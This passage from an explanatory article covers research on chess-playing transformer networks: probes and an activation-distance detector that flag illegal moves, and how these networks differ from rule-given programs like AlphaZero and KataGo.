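They then took computer-generated games of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one and trained probes on the network's internal values at that move. A probe trained to distinguish legal from illegal moves was right 89% of the time. Another that also classified the kind of violation was right 78% of the time and did worst on moves to occupied squares.

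Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the internal values travel from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖₂

where zₜ is the list of values after move t. An illegal move tends to make these steps shorter than usual, so the detector compares the four steps from the move onwards with the four before it. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scores the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Measuring the steps among the features found by a sparse autoencoder raises this to about 75%. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the basic detector catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones.

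The probes show that the network's values differ after an illegal move, but not that the network uses this difference to avoid such moves. Cao and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also inserted the illegal moves themselves, and the network would have rated most of them unlikely. An attacker succeeds by finding an illegal move that the network rates highly, so the detector might do worse on the moves an attacker finds.

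### Programs that are given the rules

These attacks cannot succeed against programs like AlphaZero or KataGo, because these programs receive the current board as input, update it by the rules after every move and consider only legal moves. They can still make bad legal moves, but a rules engine cannot detect those, so testing for them again requires an examiner to judge the moves.

The success rates also combine two weaknesses, failing to track the board and failing to learn how the pieces move. An attempt to move a piece from an empty square is clearly a tracking failure. But many of the errors in Balogh and Jelasity's tests involved a piece that was there and could not move, for instance because it was blocked or because the king was in check, and either weakness could explain those. A network that receives the board as input can have only the second weakness. *Out-of-distribution Tests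 Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies such a network, which has to learn the rules from examples.

None of the attacked networks looked ahead before moving, so the results do not show how much search would help. A rules engine that discards illegal replies would stop every illegal move, but if the network had lost track of the board, it would still choose among the legal moves based on the wrong position.
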